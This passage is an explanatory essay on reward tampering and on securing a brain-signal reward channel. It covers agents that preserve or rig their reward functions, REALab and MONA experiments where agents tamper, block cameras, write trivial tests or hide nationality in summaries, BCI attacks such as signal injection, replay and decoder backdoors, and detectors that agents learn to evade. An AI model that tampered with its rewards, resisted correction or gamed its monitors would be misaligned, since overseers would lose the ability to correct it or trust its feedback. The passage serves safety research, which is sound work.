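Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward function wrongly gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds until the machine visits the user. An ordinary reward maximiser uses the two reward tiles to set the rewards for both objects to +1, because it maximises future rewards under whatever reward function is in place when it receives them.

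Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite their own code. His solution was to have the program score its future with its current reward function. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time. At time k, an ordinary reward maximiser tries to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t. Schmidhuber's program maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which uses the settings from time k throughout. Suppose the machine flips the diamond tile to +1 and pushes a diamond into the goal area. The new function would score this +1, but the function the machine had before the flip scores it −1, so the machine has no reason to flip the tile.

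The reward function can still change, and the machine will then pursue something else. It might spend several moves pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push all the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. How the machine treats the user depends on whether it takes such reversals into account when it plans.

A machine with this foresight predicts that it will stop collecting rocks once the user corrects it. Stopping would score worse under its current reward function, so it walks around the user and keeps collecting them. It no longer has an incentive to rewrite its reward function, but it does have an incentive to preserve it, as Omohundro argued such systems would. A household machine of this kind might try to prevent a planned recalibration of the headset by booking the person a dentist's appointment for that morning.

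A machine without this foresight plans as if it would always use today's function, so it has no incentive to change or protect it. In the grid it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles to flip them, and it ends up collecting diamonds. But it is only indifferent to correction and does not seek it. It meets the user only because the user stands next to its starting square, on the way to the rocks and diamonds. If the user stood in a far corner, the machine would have no reason to go there and would carry on collecting rocks. It would also have no reason to look after the equipment that people need to correct it, so a household machine might unplug the calibration kit to use the socket for the kettle.

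Everitt and colleagues prove these results by assuming that the reward function affects the world only through the machine's actions, and that it scores the state of the world, not its own settings. For the machine with foresight, they also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. The first assumption fails if people can inspect the function, because the machine may then have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

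They see a trade-off between the two designs, because foresight protects the reward function from accidents, while a machine without foresight lets the user change that function. Designers may also make this choice without noticing. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from the actions it goes on to take, behave like the machine with foresight. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, learns as if it will always take the best action and may behave like the machine without foresight.

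For the headset, today's reward function is today's decoder plus the rule that approval is worth +1. A machine that judged its plans by this function would gain nothing by slipping false labels into the next calibration. It could still gain by pouring the person wine before giving them bad news, because today's decoder would read the relaxed brain as approving. The version without foresight also ignores corrections it could easily predict, so it may dig up the lawn today even if the person is due to recalibrate the headset tomorrow.

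### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Other designs let the machine plan for changes to its reward function but not steer them in a direction it prefers. Armstrong and colleagues define exactly what this requires. They treat a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, given everything the machine has done and observed.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10 points, while the doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, and asking the mother earns more. Both parents would answer sincerely, just as the person sincerely approves of delivered dinners when in a good mood.

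This process is *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the machine can expect to end up with, averaged over what may happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the machine's actions can reveal but not alter. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

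P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the machine's history and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The machine can affect h, and so how much it knows about μ, but it has no control over which reward function goes with which environment.

If the child knows that its parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals a fact about what both think. If each parent is instead equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child gets "banker" half the time whomever it asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, what the child learns depends on which parent it asks, and no fact about the family determines the right answer.

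Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but a process that is only unriggable can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose colour depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the program plays white and its goal should be for white to win, and tails means the same for black. Before the toss, the program can swap which goal goes with which result, without changing the colours. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process counts as unriggable. But after the swap, the program's goal is for its opponent to win, which is much easier to achieve, so it makes the swap and loses on purpose.

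Riggable processes can also lead a machine to waste reward. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking its mother, whichever career it ends up with. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point it would get after asking its father. Yet under either reward function alone, asking the father would have been better. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can cause this kind of waste once its reward functions are suitably relabelled, and that no unriggable process can.

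### Learning from what would have happened

One example of uninfluenceable learning is a value learner that treats readings as evidence about what the person wants, which it takes to be a fixed fact. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, if it knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It has no incentive to bias what it is taught, but it does have an incentive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate people by force. Its designers must also specify how readings relate to values, including readings that the machine has tampered with.

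Counterfactual learning avoids that last requirement. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a machine has to maximise the reward function that somebody will put in an envelope in an hour's time. The machine could write that function itself. If it instead has to maximise the function that somebody *would have* written had nobody switched it on, writing its own is useless, because what the machine writes is no evidence of what the person would have written.

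The same method works for any learning process. The designers choose a fixed default policy, and the machine adopts the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the default could be to walk to the user and stay there. The machine predicts that the user would then have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects them.

Armstrong and colleagues tested counterfactual learning in a small simulation of the career example. A robot starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money, worth 10 points to a banker, lies to the north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor, lies to the south. Every move costs 0.1 points. The default policy is to go and ask the mother, so the counterfactual robot treats her answer as correct. The standard robot adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and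 stays undecided between the careers if it asks neither. The researchers trained each robot 1,000 times in every situation:

| What the robot knows in advance | Standard robot | Its true score | Counterfactual robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
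| Each answer is equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but not what they think | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard robot can predict the answer and avoids asking. While the robot remains undecided, its learning process credits it with half the value of the money, or 4.9 points after deducting points for the move. Asking would reduce this to less than 1 point. A household machine could do the same by never mentioning delivered dinners to someone likely to object, as long as silence counts as "undecided".

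The comparison favours the counterfactual robot by construction, because the mother's answer counts as correct both in the "true score" and for that robot. The standard robot's failures are still instructive. In the first situation, it scores lower than it needed to even by its own reward function, because it walks to its mother for an answer it already has.

With the headset, the default could be a dull, fixed timetable with questions at set hours. The machine would try to satisfy the preferences the person would have expressed under that timetable, so it would gain nothing by picking good moments to ask. But it would have to predict how the person would have reacted to days that never happened. It could also ignore real corrections. Suppose the machine suggests a swimming class and the person loves it. Under the timetable they would never have tried swimming, so their new enthusiasm might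 not count.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want uninfluenceable learning must therefore settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This conflicts with wanting to correct a machine whose designers made a mistake. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the machine would learn in an uninfluenceable way but plan as if nobody would ever change the learning process itself. It would then have no reason to resist people who replaced that process with a fixed reward function.

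### Asking about an action the machine did not take

The evidence for these designs comes from proofs and simulations in small grid worlds. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, sought a method that works with ordinary neural networks. A standard learner gets feedback only on the action it has just taken, so if that action corrupts the feedback, the learner never gets an accurate judgement of it. In decoupled approval, the machine draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. It then adjusts only how often it chooses the action it asked about.

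The supervisor has to consider an action's long-term consequences when giving approval, so the machine only needs to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. Its discount factor, γ, is 0.

Suppose the household machine can cook lunch, which the person rates at 0.4 on average, or run a hidden transmitter, which they would rate at −0.2. While the transmitter is on, it adds 1 to every score. An ordinary learner receives 0.4 for lunch and 0.8 for the transmitter, so it learns to transmit. If a decoupled learner takes each action half the time, the transmitter is on for half of the questions about lunch and half of the questions about transmitting, so the average scores are 0.9 and 0.3. Both have risen by 0.5, which leaves the true difference of 0.6 unchanged, so the machine learns to cook lunch.

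Uesato and colleagues prove that if the corruption adds the same amount to every answer, it has no effect, on average, on learning by a standard policy-gradient method. They concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise only the answers to questions about themselves. Using the hidden transmitter would be such an action if it stayed off during questions about other things, such as lunch.

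A more realistic forgery replaces the reading instead of adding to it. If the transmitter turns every answer into +1 while it is on, the averages in the example become 0.7 for lunch and 0.4 for transmitting. Lunch still scores higher, but by only half the true margin. If the machine started out transmitting 99% of the time, the margin would be only 0.006 and learning would be very slow.

They tested their method in a simulated world where feedback is a physical object. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes this platform, which they built at DeepMind because standard test environments deliver the reward by a route that the agent cannot touch. The distance between two blocks on the floor stores the feedback. An agent corrupts the next reading if it pushes one block, and all later readings if it pushes the other.

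The main task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode. An ordinary reward maximiser ignores the apples, goes straight to the blocks and carries them off. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored value differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
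|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward maximiser with a reward it cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental bumps. The best decoupled agent matched that rate but scored about 7% lower. Most of the improvement over the ordinary maximiser came from using approval and optimising one step at a time, rather than from decoupling. The agents with ordinary approval did not go looking for the blocks, but they grabbed one if the apples led them close enough. Decoupling removed much of this behaviour. Each figure is an average over only two training runs,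 and the scores varied by up to a point between runs, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 means little.

The result for the penalty is a reason not to rely on detection. The detector had caught all the tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. A different agent that did train against it learned to shift the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

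The experiment's weak point is that the approval came from a neural network that had already been trained on the same task with a secure reward, so it could supply the value of every action. Training also took about 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues point to other work in which approval methods were used to train an agent on a simple video game with less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but nobody could supervise a household at the rate their own experiment required.

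### Rewarding one step at a time

Some tampering takes more than one step, such as pouring wine at half past two to get a better reading at three. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for such plans even when the supervisor cannot recognise them. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". At each step, the machine maximises only the immediate reward plus a supervisor's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

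reward for this step = immediate reward + approval

An ordinary reward maximiser gives pouring the wine at half past two credit for the better reading at three. A machine trained with MONA gives it credit only for what happens at half past two, including whether the supervisor thinks pouring wine is a good idea. If the supervisor sees no point in it, the machine gains nothing by pouring wine to improve the later reading.

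Farquhar and colleagues make this precise with the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use. Under MONA, later rewards do not count towards the present decision, so no chain of arrows runs from that decision through a later state or reading to a reward. A chain does run through the present approval, so the machine still has an incentive to make its action look good to the supervisor.

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' three tests, a robot in a small grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the robot first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both into the hole. Even if this takes 20 extra moves, the robot loses only 0.2 points and gains 1. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the robot optimised. With accurate approval, the robot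 that optimised a single step pushed in one box as intended, while robots that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the robot had to look further ahead to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons were long enough for the robot to do the task but too short for it to block the camera. As in REALab, though, the approval came from a solution that already behaved as intended.

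The other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that scored points by passing them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. It scored higher than the MONA version on its own tests but lower on a hidden set of good ones. The model was already good at programming, so the researchers had to prompt it to write bad code at first to leave room for improvement.

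In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for one applicant than for another, but the MONA version did not. The team once accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject. The test therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

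A variation on the loan test matters most for brain signals. The researchers let a fixed copy of the model make a decision from the summary and used the result as the approval, instead of asking whether the summary looked useful. The hidden code came back, even though the model still optimised only one step. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the supervisor, not on how it turns out.

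Because of this restriction, a MONA machine will not learn a brilliant plan that its supervisor does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval is perfect. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, MONA does at least as well as the expert. An ordinary reward maximiser will usually still get more measured reward. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought people could still monitor and correct.

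MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as giving a flattering answer or writing a program that looks up the expected test results instead of computing them. Designers have to make each step small enough for the supervisor to judge, which is hard if one action can do a lot of damage. A machine can also stumble on a longer cheat whose first move happens to look good by itself.

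Later work has mostly confirmed the camera result without extending it far. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between ordinary training and MONA and added a harder version with more boxes. It also tested several substitutes for perfect approval, including noisy approval, wrongly specified approval and approval from a learned classifier. In the pilot with learned approval, the main problem was that the robots optimised the task too weakly, not that they blocked the camera. This is only mildly reassuring, because a robot that has not learned to score once may not be capable enough to block the camera and score again.

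### Can a brain response be decoupled?

Both methods need feedback on an action that does not depend on the action's results. An error-related potential is almost the opposite, because the brain produces it when the person notices that something has gone wrong. If the machine cancels the walk and asks about lunch, the person's brain reacts to the cancelled walk, since there is no lunch to react to. Uesato and colleagues note that even ordinary supervisors may find decoupled feedback harder to give, because they have to work out what an action would have led to.

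The person could instead react to a description of the action in question, such as a picture or short animation that the machine shows them while the headset records their response. People produce error responses even when they only watch a robot, and Zhang and colleagues' decoder could tell whether people were satisfied with an image. So a decoder could probably get some information from such previews. Researchers could check how much by recording the same people's responses to a preview and to the real event, and testing how well one predicts the other.

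If the plumber is drilling while the person watches an animation of lunch, the reading will reflect both. Decoupling removes the effect of the drilling on average if it lowers every answer by the same amount, just as it removes the effect of a good mood that raises every answer equally. This would partly solve the problem of the delivered dinners, because whatever moment the machine picked, it would also ask about cooked dinners, and only the difference between the answers would matter. But a good mood may make the person especially tolerant of deliveries, and decoupling would not remove that part of the effect.

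Previews would also take many readings. Suppose an error-free decoder would give two plans average readings that differ by 0.2, on the scale from −1 to +1. A decoder that is right 80% of the time would shrink that difference to 0.12. The machine would need about 560 readings for each plan to make the difference twice its standard error, which would take nearly four months at ten readings a day in total. A finer signal than +1 or −1 would shorten this, as would a machine that could generalise from one plan to another.

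If the machine makes the previews, it can learn to make the plans it favours look attractive. MONA doesn't prevent this, because the manipulation takes only one step. A fixed program written by the designers would be safer, but it would have to depict anything the machine might do.

A quick response to a preview also lacks the foresight that MONA relies on. An animation of a glass of wine may look pleasant, and the person has to think to realise that drinking the wine would distort the next reading. They could do that thinking before the headset recorded anything, but by then they could usually just say what they thought. The headset would add information only when they had a reaction they could not put into words.

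It may therefore be better to use the brain's response to real events as the immediate reward in MONA's formula, and the person's spoken judgement of each proposed action as the approval. The machine would then gain nothing by preparing the person at half past two for a reading at three, unless they approved of the preparation. It would still gain from anything that raised the reading within a single step, such as sending a forged radio message.

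## Can the channel be secured with hardware, cryptography and cross-checks?

A machine that would gain from forging an approval may still be unable to produce one that is accepted as valid. Security engineers can make the reward channel harder to reach without changing the machine's goals, much as banks protect payments from people who still want to steal.

The household machine is an unusual adversary, because it is also the intended recipient. Security methods usually protect two parties who trust each other from somebody in between. If the machine itself checks the headset's messages, it can write a forgery and then accept it. The checks therefore have to run on hardware that the machine does not control. Suppose a small separate "reward computer" receives the readings, stores the rewards and runs the learning update, while the machine only chooses what to do in the house. Designers could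 then protect the links of the channel in several ways:

| Protection | Links it covers | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and numbered readings | Data link | A false signal that enters before the headset signs |
| Separate reward computer | Decoder, stored number | Flaws in its own hardware or software |
| Shielding and filtering | Sensor | Interference that resembles brain activity |
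| Liveness check | Sensor, data link | A convincing artificial signal |
| Comparison across sensors and people | Sensor, decoder | Anything that affects all of them at once |
| Alarm for implausible readings | Every link, after the fact | Tampering that is small or slow enough to look like ordinary error |

### Signing and numbering the readings

The headset signs a reading by combining it with a secret key to compute a short code, then sends the reading and the code. The reward computer holds the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. If the machine changes "disapproval" to "approval" on the way, the code no longer matches. Without the key, the machine can only guess the new code, and a guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

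The machine could still record a genuine approval on Monday and send it again on Tuesday. This is called a replay, and the code still matches because the message hasn't changed. To prevent it, designers include the time and a serial number in what the headset signs, or have the reward computer send a fresh random number that the headset must include in its answer. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a survey of BCI security, calls replay the simplest way to fake a brain signal. Replay works unless the system ties each recording to a session or checks that the signal is live, and many deployed systems do neither.

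A signature does not stop the machine from blocking a message. A gap in the serial numbers shows that a reading is missing, but what the machine gains by blocking it still depends on the rule for missing readings. Encryption helps because a machine that cannot read the messages has to predict which ones are −1s in order to block them selectively.

Sending the readings in a bundle helps more. If the headset stores all ten readings and sends them together, encrypted, at 7 p.m., the machine must block the whole day's readings or none. If missing readings count as 0 and each hour independently has a 70% chance of approval, blocking raises the machine's score only on the roughly 5% of days when disapprovals outnumber approvals. Even a machine that could identify those days perfectly would gain only about 0.12 points a day, compared with 3 points a day from deleting every bad reading. The drawback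 is that the machine gets no feedback until the evening.

The reward computer also has to verify that it is connected to the real headset. Manufacturers can give each device its own certificate, or derive a key from tiny physical irregularities in its chip, which avoids storing a key during production. The headset can reject software that the manufacturer has not signed, and prove to the reward computer which software it is running. According to Bagley and colleagues, earlier research has repeatedly found these protections missing from commercial wearable BCIs. Recent versions of Bluetooth can also measure the distance between two devices, which stops an attacker from relaying messages from far away but is little help against a machine in the same room.

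### Keeping the rewards and the decoder apart from the machine

Running the reward computer as a program on the machine's own hardware would be cheaper, but it would rely on the operating system to keep the two apart, and that separation has failed before. Bagley and colleagues cite Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in common processors that let one program read memory belonging to another. A third flaw, Rowhammer, let a program change values in memory it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading nearby memory. This kind of flaw is more worrying for a machine whose reward is a number in memory. Software fixes for such flaws are often incomplete, so the survey recommends treating the choice of hardware as a security decision and physically separating sensitive computations.

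Physical separation does not prevent every kind of tampering. Someone close to a device can disturb its power supply or electronics so that it skips a security check, and basic equipment for this now costs less than a few hundred dollars. A household machine that controls the electricity supply would need monitoring for the same reason.

Designers might also make the interface read-only, so that the machine can receive information from the reward computer but send nothing back. However, a learning update requires a record of what the machine did to determine which action to strengthen. If the machine supplies that record, it can report that it was making lunch when it was cancelling the walk. The reward computer therefore needs its own cameras or activity logs, which designers must also protect as part of the channel.

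The decoder could run inside the headset, so that only its estimate leaves the device. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on medical BCIs, proposes this mainly for privacy, because a compromised link would then expose simple commands instead of detailed brain recordings. In a reward channel, it would also leave the machine without raw recordings from which to learn how to make convincing forgeries.

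### Between the brain and the headset's chip

The headset signs whatever signal reaches it through its electrodes, even a false one. In a 2023 experiment that Bagley and colleagues describe, Alexandre Armengol-Urpi and two colleagues sent radio signals at EEG equipment from about three metres away. The electrode wires picked up the signals, and the equipment recorded them as brain activity. A strong enough signal replaced the person's own. The attack worked through walls, and it succeeded against a virtual keyboard, a drone control and a meditation program without access to their software.

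A headset that only records the brain can still pick up signals from outside. Shielding the wires would help, but heavy shielding does not suit something a person wears from nine to seven. Filters can remove frequencies that brains do not produce, but an attacker can choose a signal that ends up within the normal range. Monitoring the electronics for signs of interference looks promising, but nobody had adapted it to brain-computer interfaces when the survey appeared in July 2026. Implants are harder to reach because the skull weakens outside signals.

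The reward computer could also check that a living brain is producing the signal. It might play a faint tone at a random moment and look for the brain's response, which an earlier recording would not contain. But a machine with a microphone would hear the tone too, and could add an artificial response to a false signal. The false signal only has to reproduce the features that the system measures, even if it is not biologically realistic. Bagley and colleagues say that a single intercepted session provides enough information to do this for the most common features. EEG is still harder to fake than a heartbeat, because the signals from many electrodes have to be consistent with each other.

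The system could also check whose brain the signal comes from. EEG differs enough between people, and changes little enough within one person, to serve as a "brainprint". *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing how well such checks resist attack, cites an earlier attack that fooled brainprint software with imperceptible changes to the signal. The attackers needed access to the software's internal workings, which is a reason to keep these secret. A person whose brainprint leaks also cannot replace it as they could a password.

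### How easily a decoder can be misled

The decoder can give the wrong answer even if every wire and message is secure. Researchers have added tiny disturbances to EEG recordings and made brain-controlled spelling programs produce any letter they chose. Others have corrupted a small share of the recordings used to train a decoder, so that a hidden trigger made it give the output they wanted. The decoder remained accurate on clean recordings, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

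The headset's calibration sessions are an obvious opportunity for the second kind of attack. Designers cannot abolish these sessions, because decoders need regular adjustment as EEG changes with the time of day, medication and electrode contact with the skin. An attacker can make tampering look like one of these changes by shifting the signal slowly. Bagley and colleagues warn that existing methods for detecting drift cannot distinguish a deliberate shift from a natural one.

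Engineers sometimes try to prove that a decoder will tolerate small disturbances. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, audited one such proof on decoders that identify which of four movements a person is imagining. A decoder of this kind calculates a score for each possible answer and picks the highest. The certificate guarantees that

‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ Lε

where x is the recording, m(x) the list of scores, δ a disturbance no larger than ε, and L a number calculated from the decoder's layers. In other words, a small disturbance can move the scores only so far.

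The certificate can be correct but too loose to be useful. Suppose the household decoder scores approval at 2 and disapproval at 1. If L is 50 and ε is 0.25, the certificate guarantees that the scores will move by no more than 12.5, but a movement of about 1 is enough to reverse the answer. The gap between the two scores would have to exceed roughly √2 × 12.5, or 17.7, to guarantee the answer.

Bindra trained decoders on one recording session from each of nine people and tested them on another. EEGNet, the small neural network that Kim and colleagues also used, passed the certificate at every level of disturbance. No answer met the stricter condition at any level above zero. The audit then searched for the most damaging disturbance of each size, with these results:

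| Decoder | Accuracy with no disturbance | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 59.4% | 53.7% | 33.7% | 3.0% |
| CSP+LDA | 58.6% | 52.1% | 25.1% | 0.3% |
| FBCSP+LDA | 61.7% | 56.4% | 37.3% | 2.7% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The two decoders in the lower rows are older statistical methods, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks. The results do not quite support Bindra's broader claim that the gap between certificate and performance is independent of the type of decoder, because the older decoders had no certificate to pass. The certificate is also deliberately loose, and tighter calculations might give useful guarantees.

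The audit added the disturbances after the software had cleaned and rescaled the recordings, so it tested decoders, not complete devices, where filtering might remove some disturbances and let others through. Ordinary faults did similar damage. Strong high-frequency noise reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 27.6%. A sudden run of bad readings could therefore come from an attack, a loose electrode or a clenched jaw.

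The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers disturb some of the training recordings and teach the decoder to classify them correctly. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on privacy-preserving BCIs, lists several versions. One adds a detector for suspicious recordings. Another first makes the recordings more alike, and improves accuracy on both clean and disturbed signals. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, instead changed the decoder's design. Their small network classified disturbed recordings from two EEG datasets better than EEGNet and two other established networks.

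These defences are worth having, but the researchers chose the attacks in their tests, and a machine may find others. Attackers find most of the damaging disturbances by studying the decoder's internal workings, so hiding those from the machine is also useful. Bindra found that the internal features of a decoder trained only to recognise emotions could be used to identify which of 15 people was wearing the sensors 48% of the time, against 7% by chance. A machine that saw such features would learn something about how to imitate the wearer.

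### Comparing sensors and people

If one reading is unreliable, designers can take several. Three decoders that are each right 80% of the time, and err independently, give the right answer by majority vote about 90% of the time. But three electrodes on one scalp can fail together when the person climbs a ladder, and three Bluetooth headsets all fail when a microwave jams them. The earlier result on corrupted rewards assumed a limit on how many readings could be wrong, and a shared cause can easily corrupt more readings than that.

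Cross-checking works better with different kinds of sensor. The infrared method that Santaniello and colleagues used measures blood flow with light, so radio interference cannot enter through electrode wires as it does with EEG. Bagley and colleagues know of no demonstrated attack that fakes the infrared signal, but they attribute this to the systems being new. If the two sensors' readings conflict, the reward computer could discard the reading or ask the person. However, the infrared decoder was barely better than chance for new wearers, so the readings would often conflict without any tampering. Both sensors also read the same brain, so if the person has drunk two glasses of wine, both may give the same wrong answer.

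Other people could provide a check that does not depend on the wearer's brain. For example, a flatmate could report that the wearer was slamming cupboard doors during an hour that the headset scored as good. The flatmate's own headset would be less useful, because it measures what the flatmate wants.

The simplest cross-check may be to ask the person. Suppose the reward computer picks one hour a day at random and asks the person, through a channel the machine cannot reach, whether they approved of it. If the decoder is right 80% of the time and the person disapproves of 30% of hours, an honest system will record approval for an hour the person disapproved of in 6% of checks. If the machine fakes approval every hour, this mismatch will occur in 30% of checks. An alarm that goes off after four mismatches in twenty checks would catch that machine about 89% of the time, with a false alarm about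 3% of the time.

A subtler machine would fake only one in ten of the bad hours. The mismatch rate would then rise from 6% to about 8%, too small a change for twenty checks to reveal, and the machine would still gain about half a point a day. Uesato and colleagues penalised an agent for detected tampering, and it similarly learned to evade the detector. An alarm can therefore roughly limit how much a machine gains by faking, but it cannot eliminate the gain. The person's answers also cannot confirm readings of reactions they cannot put into words, and those readings were the best reason for using a headset.

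### What regulators ask for

Rules for medical devices address some of these weaknesses. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to state which parts of a learning algorithm may change on their own and which changes need new authorisation. This matters for a decoder that adapts to its wearer, because it can drift from the tested version without anyone noticing. The essay suggests keeping every past version so that clinicians can return to one that worked. With such an archive, one could also test the headset's decoder directly by running last month's labelled recordings through today's version and checking whether the answers have changed.

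The essay adds that the EU's AI Act treats AI connected to the body as high-risk and requires human oversight and controls on data. An amendment in force since July 2026 delays the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Bagley and colleagues think complying with HIPAA, the US law on health data, is far from sufficient for BCIs. They also note that BCIs have no agreed security standard like the one that protects connections to websites, and that most defences designed specifically for BCIs are still research prototypes.

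A headset that sends a household machine data about its owner's feelings doesn't treat an illness, so medical rules might not apply to it. Even if they did, a manufacturer could satisfy them by securing the headset against outsiders while still trusting the household machine to receive the data.

### Hiding the reward function, and other proposals

Long before these BCI studies, a 2014 paper by Yampolskiy surveyed ways to protect an intelligent machine's reward function. It starts from the real case of Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules. Eurisko came to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it shut itself down for the night to avoid errors. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, fixed this by moving the code that evaluated Eurisko's results out of the part that Eurisko could modify.

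Yampolskiy thinks that hiding, encrypting or hardwiring the reward function will probably work for machines less capable than people, but will backfire with superintelligent ones, for three reasons. A machine without access to its own reward function may be less capable than one with access. It may break the protection, or get someone else to do it. And if it realises that its designers have deliberately restricted it, it may try to influence them.

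The first reason seems the weakest. People cannot rewrite the parts of their brains that produce reward either, as Yampolskiy himself points out, yet they adapt to new situations very well. The other two are more serious for the household machine, which talks every day to the person who owns the reward computer. It might recommend a software update, or say that the reward computer is faulty and offer to repair it.

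Encryption also cannot fully hide what raises the reward. For the machine to learn, its rewards must eventually affect its behaviour, and after a year it has been trained on 3,650 readings. Even if it never sees the decoder, it can detect which events in the house are followed by high scores and learn, for example, that wine raises the score. Security researchers call a similar problem model stealing, in which an attacker copies a program's behaviour by studying its outputs. Encryption can still stop the machine from editing the reward function or calculating a disturbance tailored to the decoder.

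Another proposal is to let the machine change its reward function but restore the original at regular intervals. Yampolskiy objects that the machine could make the change again after each reset. Suppose each hour spent tampering loses the machine 1 point, each remaining hour until the reset earns it 1 point, and honest work earns 0.4 points an hour. With a reset every ten hours, a machine that needs one hour to tamper earns 9 − 1 = 8 points instead of 4. With these numbers, tampering is worthwhile whenever it takes less than 30% of the time between resets. Frequent resets can therefore defeat a slow attack but not one that takes seconds.

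A "revulsion" mechanism would make the machine averse to changing its reward function, but Yampolskiy expects it to have much the same shortcomings as hiding the function. It also needs a reliable way to recognise such a change, which can fail, as it did with the agent that learned to tamper without being caught by its detector. A related idea, which Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference, adjusts the rewards so that the machine neither gains nor loses from a particular event, such as a person editing its goals. This gives the machine no reason to cause or prevent that event directly, but Yampolskiy thinks it could still get round the protection indirectly or through other people.

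He is more hopeful about having machines monitor one another. A second machine that gained nothing from the forged approvals might detect them and correct the first. In a house, it could compare the headset's scores with what the cameras show. The second machine would need a separate source of reward, because two machines rewarded through the same channel would both benefit if either corrupted it.

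Yampolskiy also doubts the common view that a sufficiently rational machine would protect its own goals and so need no barrier. He imagines a machine that judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second, he argues, it would go wrong almost as soon as someone turned it on. This overstates the risk, because very few of those decisions would be about changing the reward function, and a cautious machine could refuse to make such changes at all. But the argument does show that a machine that tries to preserve its goals can still fail.

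### Where the signal came from, and whether it was freely formed

Even if all of these measures work and prove that a reading came from a particular person's brain at a particular time, they don't show why the brain responded as it did. Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, raise this problem in connection with legal responsibility. They ask whether someone using a BCI is fully responsible for a harmful command that a recording traces to their brain, given that an automatic thought they could barely control might have triggered it.

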